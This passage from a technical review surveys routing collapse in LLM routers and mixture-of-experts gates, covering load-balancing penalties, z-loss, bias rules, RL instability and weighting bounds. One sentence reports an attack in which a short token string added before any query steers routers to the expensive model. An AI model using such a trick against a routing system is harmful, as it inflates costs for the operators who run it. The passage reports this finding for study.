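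One proposed cause of routing collapse is a mismatch between the training objective and the decision. The routers learn to predict each model's score, but their choice depends only on which prediction is highest. Suppose two models score 0.801 and 0.800. Predictions of 0.701 and 0.700 are each off by 0.1 but rank the models correctly, while predictions of 0.800 and 0.801 are each off by only 0.001 but reverse their order. Squared-error loss is much lower for the second pair.

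On RouterBench, though, most ties were exact. The best two scores were equal on 94.9% of queries, and the share was the same when Lai and Ye also counted gaps of up to 0.05. Choosing the more expensive model in an exact tie wastes money but doesn't reduce accuracy. Lai and Ye have since retitled the paper *When LLM Routers Overpay*, which describes the finding better.

Ties alone also can't explain why the errors all favor the strongest model. Lai and Ye added unbiased random noise to the oracle's scores and found that its choices shifted towards that model. Some shift is expected, because noise disables the rule that breaks ties by price. But if three models tie, unbiased noise gives each about a third of the queries rather than sending them all to GPT-4.

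A more complete explanation is that the routers can't predict much about individual queries. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is then each model's average score. If the strongest model is right 80% of the time and a cheaper one 75%, the router predicts 0.80 and 0.75 for every query and always picks the strongest. This is justified if only accuracy matters and the router has no better information. It is a failure when the cheaper model would have done as well, or when the query contains useful information that the router missed.

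Lai and Ye's router, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models for each query and picks the cheaper one in a tie. In the revised paper, it matched the accuracy of the strongest RouterBench model at 89.1% of the cost of always using that model, compared with 97.5% for the best rival, but it still missed much of the possible saving.

Labels are also noisy when several models answer a query correctly but the label names only one of them. *Breaking the Tie* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every correct model a share of the label, with larger shares for models that did well on similar queries. This raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 71.30% to 79.79%. Using the best single model for each benchmark scores 78.82%, so most of the improvement came from undoing the damage done by one-model labels. Lu, Ji and colleagues also call this damage "routing collapse", but they mean poor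 accuracy on new queries, not concentration on one model.

### The accuracy plateau

If routers mostly learn which models are best on average, different designs should reach similar accuracy. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Routing Plateau*, which compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 points of one another on average. A nearest-neighbour rule, which scores each model by its results on similar training queries, came second overall. Even the best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

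For 12 of the routers, hard queries, which few models answer correctly, were analysed separately from easy ones. Hard queries made up 13% of RouterBench but accounted for 64% of the gap between these routers and the oracle. The routers hardly changed their choices on hard queries and kept favouring the models with the best overall records, even though correct answers to those queries were spread much more evenly across the models.

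On some benchmarks, two leading routers chose different models for up to 70% of queries, yet the median difference in accuracy was only 0.3 to 0.6 points. Each router solved queries that the other missed, in almost equal numbers. A router's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where it sends a particular query.

A shortage of training isn't the main cause of the plateau. Lu, Zhang and colleagues increased the training queries from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger text encoder and trained it along with the router. Together, these changes improved eight routers by 1.24 points on average but left them 13.27 points below the oracle.

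The oracle chooses a model after seeing the results, so the gap between it and a router includes luck that no router could predict. If two models each answer a query correctly half the time, independently and at random, the oracle scores 75% while no router can exceed 50%. Lu, Zhang and colleagues checked for this by sampling each answer ten times and using the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, which left about 93% of the gap, so luck explains little of it. It is unknown whether the rest can be predicted from the query text, and they suggest letting routers read part of a model's attempted answer.

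### Routers that keep many models in use

A router can avoid collapsing onto one model. In *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a router that fits a separate linear predictor of reward for each of ten language models, with a penalty for cost. They tested it on RouterArena, a benchmark of 8,400 queries that combines accuracy and cost into a score from 0 to 100.

| Routing method | Score | Share of queries to the most-used model | Models in use |
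|---|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat, the best single model | 70.31 | 100% | 1 |
| Basic router, learning only from the model it picked | 69.81 | 15.5% | 10 |
| Router submitted to the benchmark | 72.08 | 19.7% | 10 |
| Router fitted to the benchmark's own queries | 74.05 | 31.8% | 10 |
| Oracle | 80.72 | 39.4% | 10 |

The basic router spread its queries the most evenly and performed slightly worse than sending every query to one model. The better routers concentrated their queries more, and the oracle concentrated them the most. A router can therefore keep many models in use and still route poorly.

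Bao and colleagues also removed every query feature, so the router could learn only each model's average reward. It then sent every query to DeepSeek-chat. This shows that a router with no information about the query collapses even when its training works perfectly. With the features restored, the fitted router beat DeepSeek-chat by 3.7 points, so the features were useful.

### When the queries change

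A router that relies on averages from its training data can fail badly when those averages change. Garg and Sagtani tested their collapsed router on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% on Alpaca to 39.2% on MedQA, where the largest model scored 83.3%. The router sent 621 queries to models that were too small and only one to a model that was too large.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, tested whether routers could predict when a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, would fail and the query should go to GPT-5 instead. A router that used a standard text embedding, a list of numbers summarising the query, had an AUROC of 0.595 (0.5 is random guessing) on the kinds of queries it had trained on and 0.552 on unfamiliar ones. A router that used the small model's internal features, taken before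 the model wrote any answer, had AUROCs of 0.687 and 0.655, respectively.

In experiments by Wu and colleagues, better inputs and more varied training data helped more than a larger router. A linear router reached an AUROC of 0.677 on a mathematics benchmark when it used the internal features, and 0.588 when it used the model's input embeddings. Adding a hidden layer gave almost no benefit. A router trained only on Alpaca was no better than guessing on MMLU (0.494), but adding MMLU and mathematics questions to its training raised this to 0.679 without reducing its score on Alpaca. The researchers ran each experiment once, mostly with one pair of models, so small differences mean little.

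Paraphrasing a query can change which model a router picks. When Bao and colleagues paraphrased the queries, their router switched models 16.7% of the time. They then had the router pick the model with the better average in training whenever predicted rewards were within 0.02 of each other. This reduced the switches to 2.4% but lowered the score by about 0.86 points. The rule makes routing more stable by relying on the same averages that lead to collapse.

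Attackers can exploit the same sensitivity. Moslem and Kelleher describe work in which adding a short string of tokens before any query made routers choose the expensive model without reducing answer quality. They also note that few of the methods they surveyed were tested on queries unlike the training data.

### Choosing one output and mixing several

A router that picks one language model makes an all-or-nothing choice, so a tiny change in its predictions can replace the whole answer. Near-ties are much less of a problem for soft mixing, because a small change in the logits only slightly changes the output. In the foggy road example, the camera expert gives 0.9 and the LiDAR expert gives 0.2. If the camera's logit goes from 0.02 above the LiDAR's to 0.02 below, its weight falls from 0.505 to 0.495, and the combined probability moves from 0.554 to 0.547. A hard gate would jump from 0.9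 to 0.2.

Sending each query only to the top expert also exaggerates the effect of unbalanced labels. A classifier with no useful features learns the label frequencies, which were 79.3%, 10.0%, 6.5% and 4.2% in Garg and Sagtani's training data. Using these frequencies as soft weights gives a routing entropy of 0.73, about half the maximum for four experts, while picking the top expert sends every query to the same one.

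Language models and other frozen experts don't get worse when a router ignores them, so engineers can repair the system by retraining only the router. In the forecasting experiments, however, the neglected heads got no training once the gate had collapsed.

Soft mixing doesn't protect a gate whose input lacks the information needed to choose between experts. Suppose 95% of a gate's training frames are labelled for the LiDAR expert, the other 5% are foggy frames labelled for the camera expert, and nothing in the gate's input shows the fog. The gate learns weights of 0.95 and 0.05 and applies them to every frame. If the LiDAR expert gives a 0.2 probability of a car on the foggy road and the camera expert gives 0.9, the combined probability is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.235, so a vehicle that brakes at 0.6 doesn't brake.

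## Which remedies prevent collapse, and what do they cost?

Collapse comes from a feedback loop. An early lead raises an expert's logit, which increases its weight. The weights determine which experts run, and the experts that run learn most. Each standard remedy weakens one step in this loop. Most come from work on language models with dozens or hundreds of experts, and several are poorly suited to a gate over three sensors. None adds information missing from the gate's input, which is probably why the 720-run sweep in the forecasting experiments achieved so little.

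### Penalties on uneven load

Shazeer and colleagues combined random noise with two penalties. The noise acts on which experts run. Before picking the top k experts, the gate adds a random number to each logit:

z̃ᵢ(x) = zᵢ(x) + εᵢ · σᵢ(x)

εᵢ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the gate learns the noise size σᵢ(x). The noise sometimes moves an expert from just outside the top k into it, so that expert receives some training.

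The penalties act on the logits, through two extra terms in the training loss:

a · CV(importance)² + b · CV(load)²

CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across experts divided by the mean. Importance is again an expert's summed weight, and load is the number of examples it receives. Because a count has no useful gradient, the load term uses the probability that the expert would reach the top k if the gate redrew its noise. That probability changes smoothly with the logit.

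The test model had 256 experts and ran 4 of them for each word. Without either penalty, the busiest expert processed about 28% of all words, 17.8 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. With one or both penalties, perplexity fell to 35.6 or 35.7 and hardly changed as the coefficients varied from 0.01 to 1.0.

*Switch Transformers* (2021) replaced the two terms with a single product:

L = N · Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

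N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of inputs on which expert i has the highest weight, and Pᵢ is its average weight. Training adds α times this loss to the main one, with α = 0.01. For four experts, the loss takes these values:

| Shares of inputs f | Average weights P | Product loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.08 |
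| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.253, 0.249, 0.249, 0.249 | 1.01 |

When f and P agree, the loss equals 1 + CV(f)², as *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) points out, so it does the same job as the older penalties. The last row shows a weakness. If a hard gate slightly prefers the first expert on every frame, it sends every frame to that expert, yet the loss is close to its balanced value.

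Training treats the counts f as constants and changes only the weights. By the softmax identity, the gradient on one input's logit is proportional to

N · wᵢ (fᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼfⱼ)

Suppose all inputs go to the first expert. If its weight on a frame is 0.7, the gradient of the loss with respect to its logit is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. If its weight is 0.99, the gradient is 0.04. Because the gradient is smallest when the loss is highest, the loss is better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

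That may partly explain why the product loss failed to prevent collapse in *Robust Experts* (2025), which put a layer of eight experts into an image classifier. The loss failed both in ordinary training and in training on images altered to fool the classifier. A loss based on entropy spread the images more evenly across the experts, especially in training on altered images.

Too strong a load-balancing penalty can hurt a model's predictions. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested coefficients of 0, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 in a language model. Small values left the load badly uneven, and large ones made predictions noticeably worse. *Switch Transformers* found 0.01 harmless, so the safe range has to be found again for each model.

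### What an even load can hide

Suppose a gate over four experts gives each one full weight on 25 of 100 frames. Every fᵢ and Pᵢ is then 0.25 and the product loss is 1, a perfect score, but each frame depends on a single expert and has a routing entropy of zero. A second gate that gives all four experts a weight of 0.25 on every frame also has a product loss of 1, with a routing entropy of 1.39. Xu and colleagues note more generally that balancing losses act on total use, so a gate can still concentrate its weight on a few experts for individual inputs.

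The balancing loss also doesn't require the gate to divide inputs sensibly. The first gate could satisfy it by splitting the frames by weather or by some irrelevant detail of the image. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found that a balancing loss cut the imbalance between experts from around 10% to under 0.4%. The gate's average confidence stayed near 0.60 when it routed whole sentences and 0.55 when it routed single tokens, and the paper classes the routing as random with or without the loss.

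An entropy bonus can mean either of two things here, and they have different effects:

Bonus on each input: −β · (average of H(x) over the batch)

Bonus on the load: −β · H(P), the entropy of the average weights

A loss term that makes the gate mix experts on every input protects against relying on one expert, but it also gives weight to a blinded LiDAR in fog. A term that evens out the load across frames still lets the gate put all its weight on one expert in each frame, so, like the product loss, it doesn't prevent that reliance. An engineer who wants both properties has to add both terms and tune two coefficients.

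### Penalties on large logits

Large logits make a gate sharp and slow to change. The best-known penalty on them is the router z-loss from *ST-MoE* (2022):

L_z = average over inputs of S(x)², where S(x) = ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x))

The z-loss was meant to reduce numerical errors. Language models often train in a low-precision number format that would round a logit of 128.5 to 128, and in one softmax over eleven logits that error changes the top weight from 0.142 to 0.091. In tests on a language model with 32 experts, 4 of 6 ordinary runs were stable, against 3 of 3 with the z-loss at a coefficient of 0.001. Log perplexity, where lower is better, was 1.741 with the penalty and 1.755 without it, so quality didn't suffer. Adding random noise to the router's input also made all three runs stable, but log perplexity rose to 1.777. With three to six runs per setup, these quality differences are close to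 the variation between runs.

The formula for the z-loss doesn't support engineers' common use of it as protection against collapse. The z-loss penalizes the square of S, the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, and setting each logit to zᵢ = ln wᵢ makes S zero for any weights. Logits of 0, −10, −10 and −10 give the first expert 99.99% of the weight with almost zero penalty. The gradient on each logit is 2S·wᵢ, so the leading expert's logit changes fastest, falling when S is positive and rising when S is negative. Li, Jin and colleagues report that a large z-loss coefficient drove severe collapse in the last layer of language models with about 50 billion parameters.

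A penalty on the squared logits themselves, Σᵢ zᵢ², does limit the gaps. It is 300 for the logits above and 0 for equal ones. *Spatio-Semantic Expert Routing Architecture with Mixture-of-Experts for Referring Image Segmentation* (2026) pairs such a penalty with a CV penalty on the load, to limit both the logits for each input and the load imbalance across the batch. The logit penalty also makes a gate less confident when it has good reason to be confident.

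### Changing the selection directly

Wang, Gao and colleagues leave the training loss alone. Their gate adds a bias bᵢ to each expert's score when it picks the top experts, and after every batch it updates the bias:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of tokens expert i has just processed, c̄ is the average over experts, and u is a small step such as 0.001. If the LiDAR scores 0.50 and the camera 0.45, and the LiDAR has been overloaded for 30 batches, the biased scores are 0.47 and 0.48 and the camera runs. The weights that multiply the outputs don't include the bias.

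In models with 1 billion parameters that scored each expert separately with a sigmoid, the busiest expert had 4% more than the average load, compared with 72% more under the product loss, and perplexity was 9.50 compared with 9.56. With a softmax gate the load was just as even, but perplexity hardly changed (9.599 compared with 9.604).

A learned bias on expert selection adds no conflicting gradient, but it makes the model run experts the gate ranked lower. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Kimi-K3, an open language model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In some layers, the bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens, and it occasionally promoted experts the router had ranked below 400th. A soft gate runs every expert, so a bias on selection alone has no effect there, and adding the bias to the logits would change every prediction.

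Under expert choice, each expert takes the c inputs that score highest for it, rather than each input choosing its experts. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the usual setting, c = kN/E for N inputs, E experts and k experts per input on average, so every expert receives the same number of inputs. The drawback is that several experts may pick the same input while none picks another, as *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) describes.

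The selection also depends on the rest of the batch. In text, later tokens can affect which expert gets an earlier one, and so leak information about the words the model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that a model with nine such layers, each running 2 of 16 experts, could leak more than 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token. When they made experts choose within chunks of 512 tokens, the training loss dropped by about 10%. Shuffling the tokens reduced the drop, which suggests that leakage caused some of it. A car must process each frame as it arrives, so it has no batch to choose from.

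### Protecting the experts

The remaining remedies stop an expert's gate weight from determining how much it learns. If engineers train each expert alone before connecting it to the gate, an unlucky initialisation can't deprive it of training. Freezing the experts afterwards also keeps a low weight from damaging them, but they can then no longer adapt to one another.

The gate can still concentrate its weight on a few experts and be slow to recover, so it needs a sensible initialization, such as equal logits, and training data that include the conditions in which each expert is best.

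### Balanced over which inputs?

The number of inputs used to compute the penalty can matter more than the choice of penalty. Large models train on many processors, and common software computes the product loss separately on each one, often from a handful of documents. Qiu, Huang and colleagues point out in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that if a processor holds only computer code, the loss pushes its router to spread that code over every expert. They shared the counts fᵢ across processors so that the penalty covered 512 sequences instead of 4, and perplexity in their smallest model fell from 8.167 to 8.038. In a model with 15 billion parameters, increasing the number of sequences from 16 to 512 raised accuracy on school math problems from 48.1% to 54.3%.

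Balancing over the larger group helped mainly because its inputs were more varied, not because its counts were steadier. Qiu and colleagues tested this by balancing over a random sample of tokens from the whole batch, as small as one processor's share. This achieved nearly the full gain, with a perplexity of 8.041. Experts clearly favoured particular subjects only with balancing over the larger group.

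Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained 98 small models on Wikipedia text in eight languages with different scripts. They tested four balancing methods, including the product loss and the bias rule. The methods differed little once balancing covered enough sequences. When balancing covered only one sequence, weakening the product loss made the experts more specialised but the load less even, and this trade-off was nearly linear. Capping the tokens per expert and dropping the overflow prevented specialisation.

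Each language made up exactly one eighth of the data, so that balance and specialisation wouldn't conflict. Real inputs are seldom divided so evenly, but the two can coexist without such careful preparation. The image classifiers in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) had an even load across experts, and most experts still focused on one or two classes.

### Why three sensors are different

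In a language model, the experts start out interchangeable. Any of them could learn French or Python, so an even split does little harm if the batch is varied. It also saves time, because the experts often run on different processors and the slowest one holds up the rest. With three sensors, all three experts usually run anyway, so this benefit disappears.

The sensors aren't interchangeable either. Suppose the LiDAR expert is best on 80% of frames, the camera on 15% and the radar on 5%, and a hard gate always picks correctly. The gate's product loss is 3 × (0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025) = 2.0, twice the balanced value. Forcing equal shares across the three sensors would move 47% of the frames to a worse sensor. If the best sensor for a frame is right 95% of the time and its replacement 75%, overall accuracy falls from 95% to about 86%.

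A coefficient of 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the loss in this example, so a weak penalty may be harmless, but Kiselev's scans of penalty strength suggest it may also be ineffective. A gentler design would penalise only shares below a floor, for example with the term max(0, 0.05 − Pᵢ)², which is zero for a sensor that gets at least 5% of the weight. None of the studies above tested a floor penalty on a sensor gate.

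Driving data come as continuous recordings, so a batch may contain only foggy frames, and a balancing penalty would then spread them over all three sensors. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) analyse a linear router whose inputs all share one component, such as the topic of a document. They prove that, for small logits, a router close to the minimum of a balancing loss must give every expert nearly the same score for that component. In a foggy batch the shared component is the fog, which is the information the gate most needs. Mixing weather conditions within each batch reduces the problem.

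### When the load looks healthy

The usual load statistic measures how far the busiest expert's token count exceeds the average, but recent work on very large models has found failures it misses. Li, Jin and colleagues studied models that use 8 of 512 experts per token, and describe two opposite problems. A few experts dominate in later layers, while in early layers tokens are spread evenly but the router barely distinguishes between experts, so many of them learn much the same thing.

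Token counts can also hide the dominance of a few experts. Suppose each token runs two of four experts, half the tokens use experts 1 and 3, the other half use 2 and 4, and experts 1 and 2 each get 0.9 of the weight on their tokens. All four process the same number of tokens, so the excess is zero. By weight, the shares are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the excess is 80%. Li, Jin and colleagues recommend tracking both numbers.

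Jin and colleagues found a more complete failure in models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, even though these models already used the bias rule. In the lower layers, the experts' parameters shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their starting size, while the training loss, validation loss and load all looked normal. Removing every routed expert from such a layer hardly changed the model's quality.

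The optimiser, AdamW, was part of the cause. It has a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the gradients in those layers were so tiny that this constant suppressed the updates while weight decay kept shrinking the parameters. Lowering the constant stopped the shrinkage but did not bring a matching gain on downstream tasks. A temporary extra loss worked better. It trained an early layer to predict the next token by itself, without relying on later layers. In the larger model, applying this loss for 4,000 of 135,000 steps prevented the shrinkage and raised the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, by 2.8 points. The same idea is easier to use in a sensor system, since each expert makes a complete prediction and can have its own loss.

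### Collapse during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can destabilize a router that worked well after pretraining. The model writes answers, and training then reweights each token by the ratio of its probability under the updated model to its probability under the old one. If the update has changed which experts process a token, the two probabilities come from different sub-networks and the ratio is misleading.

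*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) uses "routing collapse" to mean that experts stop specialising and the model degrades, even if no single expert takes everything. Verma tested remedies in a model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. Roughly 10% of tokens changed their top expert in a single update, and a run with per-token ratios failed at step 10. With one ratio for each whole answer, which averages out the changes, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 steps. Freezing the router and adding noise to its input also prevented collapse, though freezing left the model less capable. These results come from a few runs by one practitioner, and a later short run with per-token ratios remained stable.

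*Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) instead gives less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted, with a floor on the weight. Floors of 0.5 and 0.8 did about equally well. A floor of 0.2 was worse because it reduced the training signal too much.

### Are balanced experts specialised?

Evidence on language models gives reason to doubt that experts specialise in ways a person would recognise. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show that a linear router sends similar internal features to similar experts, and they confirm this in five trained models. But those features don't follow human categories closely. They ran solutions to 30 mathematics problems, written by many different models, through three mixture-of-experts models. Two different models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, about the same overlap as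 between one model's solutions to different problems.

They also kept only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers of one model, chosen by their use on a single paragraph. The prediction loss rose by less than 10% on several kinds of ordinary prompts, but it rose substantially once the model's written answers were included. An expert that looks redundant on one kind of input can therefore matter on another. For the same reason, it is risky to prune or ignore a sensor after testing it only in good weather.

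Representation collapse is a separate problem that affects the features, not the weights. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* that routing by similarity pulls each token's features towards the vector of the expert that receives it, so tokens bunch together and lose detail. This can happen even when the load is perfectly balanced. Their remedy projects the features into a few dimensions and scores them on the surface of a sphere, much like the cosine gate described earlier. It brought consistent gains on seven multilingual benchmarks.

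### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Why the weight concentrates, or an expert goes to waste | Remedy that fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental early lead among interchangeable experts | Load penalty or bias rule, over a varied batch | Some inputs go to a less suitable expert |
| One sensor's expert learns faster than another's | Train each expert alone first, or give each its own loss | Extra training, less division of work |
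| Logits grew large before the experts had learned | Higher starting temperature, squared-logit penalty | Less sharp weights where sharpness is right |
| The gate's input lacks the needed information | Better input | New features to build and check |
| One answer dominates the labels | Labels or a loss that reflect the cost of each mistake | More labelling, more tuning |
| Experts stay idle although the load is even | Temporary loss for each neglected expert or layer | Extra computation early in training |
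| Routing shifts during reinforcement learning | One ratio per answer | Coarser training signal |
| One expert really is best | None | None |

For a gate over a few sensors, pretraining the experts and giving the gate an informative input should come before any balancing penalty. A penalty makes sense only if a competent expert still gets almost no weight and moving some weight to it lowers the loss on held-out frames. Modality dropout, which randomly removes one sensor's input during training, is another way to make the gate use the other sensors.

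## When does weighting each input separately beat fixed weights?

A gate that keeps every expert in use can still predict no better than fixed weights, which need no extra network and can't collapse. Engineers add gates to make the combined prediction more reliable, and they can measure reliability by accuracy, calibration and robustness. Accuracy is how often the prediction is right, or how close it comes. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches how often the prediction is right. For example, when a calibrated detector reports a 0.8 probability of a car, a car is there 80% of the time. Robustness is how well accuracy and calibration hold up when conditions differ from training, such as when noise corrupts one sensor.

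The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. If a detector reports 0.9 confidence on half of its predictions but only 80% of those are right, and its confidence matches its accuracy in every other bin, its ECE is 0.05.

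### The covariance bound

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data*, set out a formal case for sample-wise weighting. They consider a two-class task in which each expert outputs a score and the system adds up the weighted scores. Let ℓᵢ be the logistic loss of expert i on its own. This loss is convex, so the loss of a weighted average never exceeds the weighted average of the losses:

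ℓ(Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ

Averaging over all inputs splits each term on the right in two:

avg(wᵢℓᵢ) = avg(wᵢ) · avg(ℓᵢ) + Cov(wᵢ, ℓᵢ)

The covariance is negative if the expert tends to get more weight where its loss is low. Under fixed weights it is zero, because the weight never changes. Nobody can observe an expert's average loss on all future inputs, so the theorem replaces it with the average loss on the training data, L̂ᵢ, plus a term Rᵢ that grows with the expert's flexibility. With K experts and N training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

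error ≤ Σᵢ avg(wᵢ) · (L̂ᵢ + Rᵢ) + Σᵢ Cov(wᵢ, ℓᵢ) + K · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

A second theorem gives the conditions under which a gate's bound is no higher than that of fixed weights. For every expert, the gate's average weight must equal the fixed weight, and the correlation between the expert's weight and its loss must be zero or negative.

Suppose the camera expert has a loss of 0.2 on half of the inputs and 1.0 on the other half, and the LiDAR expert has the reverse. Equal fixed weights give an average weighted loss of 0.6. A gate that gives a weight of 0.9 to the better expert on every input reduces this to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28, while one that gives 0.9 to the worse expert raises it to 0.92. Each expert's average weight stays at 0.5 in both cases, so the whole change comes from the covariance between each expert's weight and its loss, which is −0.16 per expert for the good gate and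 +0.16 for the bad one.

A gate that picks the better expert on a share s of inputs has a weighted loss of 0.92 − 0.64s, which is below 0.6 once s exceeds a half. Fixed weights are harder to beat when one expert is usually better. If the camera expert has the lower loss on 80% of inputs, always using the camera gives a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36, and the gate has to pick correctly on more than 87.5% of inputs to do better. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it compares a gate only with fixed weights that match the gate's own average weights, and other fixed weights may do better.

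### Why a lower bound can come with worse predictions

The theorem compares upper limits on the error, and a gate with the lower limit can still have the higher error. In this invented case, a positive score means that an expert has the right answer:

| | Better expert's score | Worse expert's score | Gate's weight on the better expert | Score with equal weights | Score with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
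| Easy half of the inputs | 10 | −2 | 0.9 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Hard half of the inputs | 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.7 |

If the camera and the LiDAR alternate as the better expert, each has an average weight of 0.5. The covariance is −0.09 for each expert, so the gate meets both of the theorem's conditions, and its weighted loss is 0.70 compared with 0.89 for equal weights. But the gate raises the loss of the combined prediction from 0.25 to 0.55, because it gets the hard half of the inputs wrong, while equal weights get them all right. The gate's negative covariance comes from the easy inputs, where the confident expert already outweighed the other with equal weights.

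The bound also leaves out how the experts' errors can cancel. For squared error, the loss of the combined prediction equals the weighted loss minus the spread of the experts' outputs, which ensemble researchers call diversity. A gate that minimises only the weighted loss therefore ignores the benefit of combining experts that err in opposite directions.

Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, tested whether this matters by training mixtures of small networks on two image tasks and two tabular ones. The gates learned only from the weighted loss in one version and also from the diversity term in the other. Training the experts on diversity can make them individually worse, so neither version did this. Gates that learned from diversity performed about 5% better on average on every task except recognizing house-number digits. The quantity in the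 covariance bound is thus a usable training target for a gate, but not the best one.

Cao, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Dynamic Fusion*, extended the bound with covariances between each expert's weight and the other experts' losses. They conclude that an expert should get more weight when the others have high losses. For a softmax gate, this extension doesn't change the total. The weights sum to one, so the other experts' combined weight is 1 − wᵢ, and its covariance with ℓᵢ is −Cov(wᵢ, ℓᵢ). Substituting this into their formula gives back Σᵢ Cov(wᵢ, ℓᵢ), the original covariance term.

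### Predicting where an expert will err

A negative covariance requires a gate that can predict each expert's errors from the input. Zhang and colleagues assume that their uncertainty estimate rises with the expert's loss, and they set each expert's weight to a decreasing linear function of that estimate. They use the energy score as the estimate, which is low when an expert gives at least one class a high score and high when all its class scores are low.

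The energy score did not track the loss well enough by itself, so the method adds a training term that pushes the weights to rank examples in the opposite order to each example's average loss. The average is taken over many passes through the data, since networks tend to learn clean examples earlier than noisy ones. An example's final training loss is useless for this because large networks drive almost all of these losses to zero.

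On a dataset of food photographs with text, the strength of the correlation between weight and loss was 0.50 on clean test data and 0.74 under heavy noise, compared with 0.16 to 0.51 for four other uncertainty measures. Zhang and colleagues report only mild correlations on two datasets of indoor scenes. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Dynamic Alignment and Calibration for Multimodal Learning* that strictly tying weights to confidence might be unreliable when the experts are about equally confident, because it may keep the model from using information that is available only when their inputs are combined.

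Cao and colleagues trained 50 models on indoor scenes and counted how many had a negative covariance term. On clean data, more than 50% did when the weights used only each expert's own predicted confidence. A gate trained to set these weights therefore doesn't always produce a negative term, and whether it does can depend on the random seed.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have studied weighted combinations of predictions for over fifty years, and their results, summarised in *SpatialDuet* (Tran Thanh, 2026), are less favourable to estimated weights. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 that a combination of two forecasts, weighted according to their error variances and covariance, can be more accurate than either. Later work found that weights estimated from past data often do worse than a simple average, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Stock and Watson documented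 it in 2004, and Smith and Wallis attributed it in 2009 to errors in estimating the weights.

The size of that error can be worked out for two forecasts. Let σ₁² and σ₂² be their error variances, with independent errors that average zero. With a weight w on the first, the variance of the combined error is

V(w) = V* + (σ₁² + σ₂²) · (w − w*)²

where w* = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) is the best weight and V* = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) is the variance it achieves. Equal weights cost (σ₁² + σ₂²)(½ − w*)² on top of V*. A weight estimated by regression from n past cases misses w* by a random amount, and on average this costs about V*/n.

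If two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.2, the best weight on the more accurate one is 0.545, which gives a variance of 0.545, compared with 0.55 for the simple average. Estimating the weight can reduce the variance by at most 0.0045, so the estimated weight beats the average only after about 120 cases. If the variances are 1 and 2, the possible reduction is 0.083 and about 8 cases are enough. The simple average is hard to beat when the forecasts are about equally good, because there is little to gain and estimating the weight always adds some error.

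A sample-wise gate is harder to estimate than fixed weights because it needs a good weight for each kind of input. A gate with separate weights for ten kinds of weather would need about 120 cases of each to beat the average when the experts' error variances are 1 and 1.2. Thick fog makes up about 0.01% of typical North American driving, by the figure cited earlier, so collecting 120 foggy frames would take about 1.2 million randomly chosen frames. If one expert has twice the error variance of the other in fog, about 80,000 frames would be enough. The real numbers are higher because neighbouring frames of a recording are nearly identical. Sample-wise weighting is most promising where the experts' relative accuracy changes a lot between conditions and the training data contain plenty of each condition.

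### Shrinking uncertain weights

Tran Thanh's system aims to reduce estimation error. It combines two frozen models that answer spatial questions about videos and images, such as how large a room is or which object is to the left. One model was trained on many spatial questions, and the other has an encoder for three-dimensional geometry. The system's weights vary by question type rather than by individual question, which puts it between fixed and sample-wise weighting.

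For each type, the router measures the gap d̂ between the two models' scores on labelled questions and the standard error σ of that gap. It then pulls the gap towards μ, the average gap over related question types:

d̃ = (τ²d̂ + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

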